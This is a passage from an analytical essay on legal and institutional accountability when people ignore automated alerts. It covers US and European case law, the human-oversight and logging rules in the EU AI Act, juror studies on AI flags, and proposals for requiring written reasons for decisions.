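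These are good objections to a low reporting threshold, but they are weaker against a duty to keep records. A company could report only the clearest threats and still record why it did not report the next most serious ones. However, staff who have to justify only their decisions not to report may report anything doubtful, much as banks file reports to protect themselves. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits already put pressure on OpenAI to report more, since the plaintiffs blame it for telling the police too little.

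Staff should therefore have to give a reason whether or not they refer an account, and the reason for a referral should include why it was justified to expose someone to the police. An outside body, such as Canada's AI Safety Institute, could then read a random sample of referred and unreferred cases with the names removed. It would see some private conversations, which is a real drawback, but the people in them would face much less risk from an auditor than from a mistaken referral. The police would also have to tell OpenAI what they found, because its reviewers can't otherwise learn which of their referrals were mistakes.

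## Who answers for an ignored alert in law, and who should

The Tumbler Ridge families can at least sue OpenAI, which is a private company. In the United States, someone harmed after police or a government agency ignored an alert usually has a weaker claim. The federal Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from one another, so it isn't enough to show that officials knew of a danger and did nothing.

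### Joshua DeShaney and Jessica Gonzales

The rule comes from the case of Joshua DeShaney, a small boy in Winnebago County, Wisconsin. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the county was first warned in January 1982, when his father's second wife complained to the police. A caseworker later recorded suspicious injuries and her belief that someone in the household was abusing him, but did nothing more. In 1984 Joshua's father beat him so badly that he never recovered. The Court ruled in 1989 that the county had not violated Joshua's rights by failing to act on these warnings, because the Due Process Clause limits what the state may do to people and doesn't guarantee them a minimum level of safety.

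The federal appeals ruling *First Midwest Bank v. City of Chicago* (Sykes, 2021) described two narrow exceptions. The state must look after people it has locked up, so an ignored alarm from a jail cell can support a claim. The state may also be liable if it put someone in a danger they would not otherwise have faced. Someone attacked by a person on an ankle monitor might argue that the court created the danger by releasing the attacker. But the risk must be to a foreseeable group of people, a general risk of indefinite length is not enough, and the officials' conduct must "shock the conscience". A stranger attacked on a train, as Bethany MaGee was, would struggle to meet that test.

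Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, and Colorado law appeared to require the police to enforce it. In June 1999 he took their three daughters in breach of the order. She contacted the Castle Rock police repeatedly that evening and night, and they kept telling her to wait. He killed the girls. Scalia (2005) wrote for the Supreme Court in *Town of Castle Rock, Colorado v. Jessica Gonzales* that she had no constitutionally protected interest in having the police enforce the order. The vote was 7–2, according to JURIST's *Police immunity in enforcing restraining order ruling [US SC]* (2005).

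Scalia relied partly on a long tradition of police using discretion even when a law seems to allow none. A police order to answer every gunshot alert, like Chicago's, would therefore probably not give a victim a constitutional claim if officers did not respond. In 2011 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that the United States had violated Gonzales's rights, but American courts do not have to follow its findings. States can allow victims to sue under state law, although many protect the police through immunities.

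### Atlantic City's ignored warnings

A victim has a better chance if the police caused the harm themselves. Federal law lets people sue a city over a violation of their constitutional rights, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is not liable just because it employs the officer responsible. The victim has to show that a city policy or established custom caused the violation.

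If the policy does not itself break the law, the victim must also prove "deliberate indifference". Sykes explains that this means the city consciously disregarded the fact that its action would obviously lead to violations. Even gross negligence is not enough. *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) allowed claims over poor training on this basis. *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) showed how hard such claims are to win. John Thompson had spent 14 years on death row after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a laboratory report. The Supreme Court overturned his $14 million award because he had not shown a pattern of similar violations, even though Louisiana courts had reversed four other convictions over withheld evidence in the previous ten years.

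Alerts about officers could help prove such a pattern, since software produces them by counting similar events. They could also show that the city knew. Schwartz (2025), in the Columbia Law Review, treats notice, deliberate indifference and causation as separate obstacles for people suing cities, and discusses how information a city disregarded can help make it liable.

David Castellani's lawyers used alerts in this way. In June 2013 Atlantic City police arrested Castellani, who was 20 and drunk, outside a casino. Officers had him on the ground when a dog handler, Sterling Wheaten, brought in his dog, and Castellani needed more than 200 stitches. The court's July 2017 opinion in *Castellani v. City of Atlantic City et al* lists at least 22 times that Wheaten triggered the department's early warning system before 2013. He had never faced discipline. There was evidence that the chief knew that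 several of the officers triggered the system every year and that nobody ever spoke to them about it. A former chief testified that there was no early warning system "really to speak of".

The city replied that complaints are not proof of misconduct, and that Castellani's own expert had found no pattern of excessive force across the department. It also said that state guidelines prevented the chief from using earlier unproven complaints against an officer to uphold a new one. The first point is fair, because busy officers attract complaints too. But between 2007 and 2014 the department upheld two of 570 complaints about excessive force, so a lack of upheld complaints is weak evidence of how officers behaved. The guidelines also didn't stop anyone from talking to Wheaten or retraining him.

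The judge decided only that a reasonable jury could find the city deliberately indifferent. No jury decided the question because the city settled for $3 million, which its insurance covered, according to BreakingAC's *Atlantic City to pay $3 million in 2013 excessive force case*. The city also had to file its dog-training certificates with the court for a year. Castellani's lawyer said the department had never opened an internal investigation into the arrest.

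One sergeant who helped choose new dog handlers had acted on the alerts by recommending in writing that commanders re-evaluate candidates who had "tripped the Early Warning System". Wheaten became a handler anyway, and the city could not find its final report on the selection. Castellani also sued the sergeant, but the judge dismissed that claim because the sergeant did not make policy and there was no sign that he had chosen Wheaten. That seems right, since he had passed the warning to the people with the power to act on it.

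Steven Stadler's case against the same city did reach a jury. Police arrested him in March 2013 after an officer saw him breaking into a coin box at a car wash, and a police dog bit him badly. Kugler (2017), the judge who let the case go to trial, described three other officers who had triggered the warning system with no result, and another who regarded his alerts as a "paperwork thing". BreakingAC's *Two Atlantic City officers cleared, city liable in excessive force case* (2018) reported that the jury blamed the department's policies and ordered the city to pay $300,500. The jury cleared two of the officers and found that the dog handler had used excessive force, but he did not have to pay anything.

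A much larger award, against the city of Chicago, was later overturned. The jury in that case concluded that in January 2010 an off-duty police officer, Patrick Kelly, shot his friend Michael LaPorta in the head after a night of drinking. The city said that LaPorta had shot himself. The jury also found that Chicago's failure to maintain an adequate early warning system, along with its weak investigations and discipline, had caused the shooting.

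| Case | Alerts | Who caused the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castellani | Officers triggered them; nobody responded | On-duty police | $3 million settlement |
| Stadler | Officers triggered them; nothing followed | On-duty police | $300,500 verdict |
| LaPorta | No adequate system | Off-duty officer | $44.7 million verdict, reversed |

Sykes reversed the award in 2021, holding that the DeShaney rule applied because Kelly had acted as a private citizen. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Nahmod Law's *The Intriguing Intersection of DeShaney and Monell Liability* (2023), whose author had advised LaPorta's law firm, called this an unusual use of DeShaney. But the result follows from the principle that a city answers only for violations of constitutional rights. The drawback is that the quality of the warning system did not affect the outcome, so Chicago would have won even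 if its software had flagged Kelly every month and nobody had read the alerts.

These cases could also give cities a reason to avoid alerts, because a law that punishes only ignored alerts rewards departments that have none. Atlantic City's alerts became evidence of what its chief knew, and a department that never generates alerts has fewer records to hand over. Louisville Public Media (2020) reported that police in Louisville, Kentucky, had software that could send warnings about officers but chose not to turn that function on. A lawyer for the family of Breonna Taylor, whom Louisville police killed in March 2020, believed the warnings might have flagged one of the officers involved. There is no evidence that the department left the function off to avoid liability.

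### What European authorities ought to know

The European Court of Human Rights starts from the opposite principle, that states must sometimes protect people from private violence. *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and killed his father. The court held that a state violates the right to life if

- the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes, and
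- they failed to take reasonable steps within their powers that might have avoided it.

The Osman family lost on this point because the court found the police could not have known the risk was real and immediate. The court also said the duty must not place an impossible burden on the police, who have to choose between competing demands.

In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the court applied the test to domestic violence. In May 2012 a woman reported her husband's violence and threats, and the police banned him from the family home. Three days later he shot their son at the boy's school. The court said that authorities must respond immediately and make an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment of the risk. They can't rely only on the victim's view of the danger, and they must also consider whether children are at risk. The court regarded standard checklists as helpful and wanted at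 least a basic record of the assessment. It also told authorities to take into account that domestic violence tends to recur and escalate when they judge whether a risk is "immediate", so the test is less strict than OpenAI's original search for imminent planning.

The court found, by ten votes to seven, that Austria had not violated the boy's right to life, because the police had responded quickly and could not have foreseen an attack at the school. A state can therefore meet its duty even if someone it tried to protect dies, because the court judges officials by what they could have known at the time.

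Neither judgment involved an automated alert. But "ought to have known" would probably cover an alert that sat unread in a police inbox if it showed a serious risk to a particular person, because the police had the information and could have read it. A tamper alert from the ankle monitor of a man who had threatened to kill his wife would be a strong example. Lawrence Reed's curfew alerts would be a weaker one, because they did not identify a victim or suggest that he was about to attack anyone. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), the court accepted that states also have a duty to protect the general public from dangerous prisoners on leave, but it again found no violation.

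The volume of alerts matters too. If a force receives 500 false alerts for every nine real ones, as in the example of a detector for rare events, a court could reasonably find that officers had no duty to act on every one. It might then ask why the force chose that detector or did not hire enough people to check its alerts.

American law usually gives an official who didn't look at a warning a better defence than one who did. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a prison official is liable for failing to protect an inmate only if the official actually knew of a substantial risk and disregarded it. An official who should have noticed the risk but didn't is not liable, although a jury may infer that the official knew if the risk was obvious. Under this test, a guard who opened an alert and dismissed it is in more legal danger than a colleague who never opened one. Leaving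 alerts unread protects cities less. The Castellani opinion cites an earlier ruling under which a jury could infer from repeated complaints that a police chief "knew, or should have known" about an officer's violence.

Under either system, a written reason would change the evidence. An officer who writes "looked at his history, no threats, called her and she is staying with her sister" shows that they knew about the alert, but also gives a court good grounds to think they took it seriously.

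### The EU's right to disregard a machine

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

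The European Commission's *AI Act* lists remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, as a high-risk use. The list also covers certain police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and systems that set priorities for emergency calls. Spain's VioGén and Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software have similar uses. An ankle monitor that sends an alert whenever its wearer crosses a line on a map is probably too simple to count as AI, so the Act would not cover many of the alerts that officials ignore.

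These rules are not in force yet. Article 14 will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, but the delay leaves the people those systems affect without the Act's protections for longer.

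### Two people for a face match

The European Commission's *Article 14* is stricter about remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The authorities most likely to detain someone over a mistaken match may therefore not need a second person to verify it.

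The check has a drawback that the rule does not address. Suppose a system produces 100 matches, of which 50 are correct, and each checker accepts 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | One checker | Two checkers who must both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches acted on | 10 | 2 |
| Correct matches dismissed | 5 | 9.5 |

The second checker prevents eight mistaken stops and loses between four and five correct matches. That's a good exchange for most uses, but probably not if the match is to a man on his way to kill someone. These figures hold only if the checkers work independently. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and tends to agree with it, the check will prevent fewer mistakes. The rule also applies only to acting on a match, so one person can still dismiss a correct match alone.

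Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the logs of remote biometric systems must identify the people who verified each result. Organisations that use high-risk systems generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports that the 2026 changes postponed these logging duties without altering them. According to the Act's introductory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people had clicked "confirm", but not whether they had looked at the photographs or why they agreed.

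Article 14 doesn't require overseers to give a reason for disregarding a system, but it doesn't prevent an organisation from asking for one. An operator can be free to disregard the system and still have to explain the decision so that someone can check it afterwards, just as a judge can be free to depart from a sentencing guideline and still have to write down why.

An organisation could still undermine the right to override in practice. Few operators will override a match if doing so means filling in four pages while someone waits at the counter, or if managers discipline staff for every override that turns out badly. To protect the right, an organisation could let the override take effect at once, ask for the reason within the same shift, and judge the decision on what the operator knew at the time.

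### How jurors judge a missed warning

Operators also have to consider how a jury would judge an ignored alert. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

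| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct flag than for missing the problem without AI. This is partly fair, because a flag is a reason to look at the scan again and suggests that the problem was visible. But the participants knew that the patient was ill, and the radiologist had to decide whether to believe the flag without knowing that. The AI's agreement with the radiologist did little or nothing to reduce the blame.

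Telling participants how often the AI was wrong removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. An organisation that measures how often its alerts are right can therefore help protect staff who sensibly dismiss them. Most of the police departments and courts in the earlier cases had no such figure to give a jury, and several systems were right far less than half the time.

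In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI. Participants were more lenient towards a doctor who gave standard care, and even more lenient if the AI had recommended it. Doctors who gave standard care after rejecting the AI's advice to give unusual care did not get the same extra leniency. Doctors who want to avoid blame therefore have a motive to follow an AI whenever it recommends standard care.

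People may also blame a human more readily than a machine. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) told volunteers about fatal crashes in which a person and a car shared the driving. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the driver more than the car.

All three studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear evidence for days and argue with each other before deciding. None of the studies tested whether a written reason protects the operator. Bernstein's method could easily test this by telling half of the participants that the radiologist had recorded "reviewed the flagged area, consistent with an old scar" and showing the other half no note. If even a poor note reduced blame, lawyers would soon tell doctors to write one every time.

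### The case for giving reasons

Supporters of a duty to explain can point out that careful and careless dismissals look the same in a log. Both the victim of an ignored alert and a careful operator accused of negligence have an interest in establishing which it was. In Castellani's case, the court would have learned more from even one memo explaining why nobody had spoken to Wheaten than it did from 22 unanswered alerts.

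There is some evidence that a duty to explain can change decisions as well as record them. Doctors in the antibiotic trial prescribed less when colleagues could read their reasons. But supervisors' reviews of police officers show that required explanations easily become formulaic, so someone has to read what operators write and question bad answers.

Critics worry that having to write a reason for overruling an alert makes operators too obedient, much as a similar duty may encourage banks to file needless reports. The juror experiments make this worry more plausible, because blame for overruling a correct alert gives operators another reason to obey, besides avoiding the trouble of writing.

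Suppose an officer thinks an alert has a 10% chance of being right. Ignoring a correct alert would bring five units of blame, and acting on a wrong one would bring one unit. Writing a reason takes effort that bothers the officer as much as half a unit of blame.

| Rule | Expected burden of ignoring | Expected burden of acting | Easier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0.5 | 0.9 | Ignore |
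| Reason only for ignoring | 1.0 | 0.9 | Act |
| Reason for either choice | 1.0 | 1.4 | Ignore |

Requiring a reason only for ignoring the alert tips the officer into acting on something they think is 90% likely to be wrong. Requiring a reason for either choice adds the same effort to both, so it doesn't favour either one. The officer still has to think about the decision, and someone can check the reason. Writing two sentences for each of 8,500 alerts a week would be impractical, so an organisation could require reasons for a random sample, plus every decision to arrest or search someone.

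*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment that supports this resolution of the dispute. Students on a simulated flight task who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others. Having to account for something else, such as their response times, did not have the same effect. A laboratory experiment with students can't settle what police officers would do. But it suggests that accountability need not make people defer to the machine, provided they answer for whether they were right rather than for disagreeing with it.

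The critics are therefore right about most existing rules, which require an explanation for only one of the two choices, but they haven't shown that every duty to explain has this effect. Nobody has run a trial in a police force in which some officers explain every decision in a sample, some explain only the alerts they ignore, and some explain nothing.

### Blame for the people who chose the system

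Another objection is that both sides are arguing about the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some operators to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but these operators protect the technology and the organisation behind it, because they take the blame for an accident even if they had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest. Early accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes. The pretrial officer responsible for Lawrence Reed could have been blamed in a similar way,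 even though the rules let most absences wait and gave the officer no power to arrest him.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress the official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that most research shows people can't reliably carry out the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make things worse by giving governments false confidence in poor systems and letting agencies and software companies shift the blame onto junior staff.

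The European rules could have this effect too. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. An organisation could then use a long manual to shift blame onto an overseer who missed part of it.

Green wants to move the duty to give reasons from the operator to the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to justify it in writing and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. Without that evidence, it could not use the algorithm to guide its staff. The agency would also have to publish the justification, which would need to pass a public, democratic review before the agency could use the algorithm.

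This puts the burden where one explanation can prevent the most errors. In *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, Adensamer and Klausner (2021) give the example of a biased caseworker who handles 12 cases a day and so affects about 3,000 people a year. Software with the same bias can affect 900,000 if 300 caseworkers have to use it. A badly chosen alert threshold can likewise affect the work of every operator who uses the system.

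Adensamer and Klausner also propose a limit on personal blame: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." Police officers who must use a system they did not choose and can't check should not answer for its hidden discrimination. But they warn of a "responsibility vacuum" in which managers, programmers and officers each blame someone else. They are particularly wary of taking responsibility away from police officers, because officers who discriminate are already difficult to discipline.

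That warning is a good reason not to excuse every operator. The border inspector at Champlain had a clear instruction on his screen, enough time to follow it and colleagues nearby who could examine the traveller. The Seattle officers who stayed at the union building knew a witness had seen a bleeding man. None of them needed to know how software works, and better management would not have made either decision reasonable. An operator who could read the alert, had time to consider it and had the power to respond should have to explain what they did.

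Green's evidence also doesn't show that human oversight is useless. Call screeners in Allegheny County caught some of the wrong scores their software displayed. If the county had removed their discretion because people are unreliable, it would have lost those corrections. Green doesn't propose removing discretion, but wants agencies to test their oversight before relying on it.

Under Green's plan, the public approves a system before an agency starts to use it, but alerts often go wrong later, as caseloads grow or managers cut staff. US Bank's caps were a choice about staffing as well as software. Public support also doesn't prove that a system works. Chicago's voters backed the return of gunshot detection while researchers still disagreed about whether it saved lives.

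A yearly review would deal better with such changes. A named senior official could report how many alerts the agency received, how many nobody opened in time and how often a checked sample proved correct. The official would then have to add staff, change the threshold or switch the alert off, and sign the decision. If the official changed nothing, the signature would be evidence that the agency knew about the problem, which people suing American cities often struggle to prove. The fine on Michael LaFontaine shows that, in banking, a regulator can hold a manager personally responsible for such a choice. The official should also have to sign any decision not to use alerts that the agency's software can already produce. Otherwise, the safest course for a police chief would be to leave them switched off, as Louisville did.
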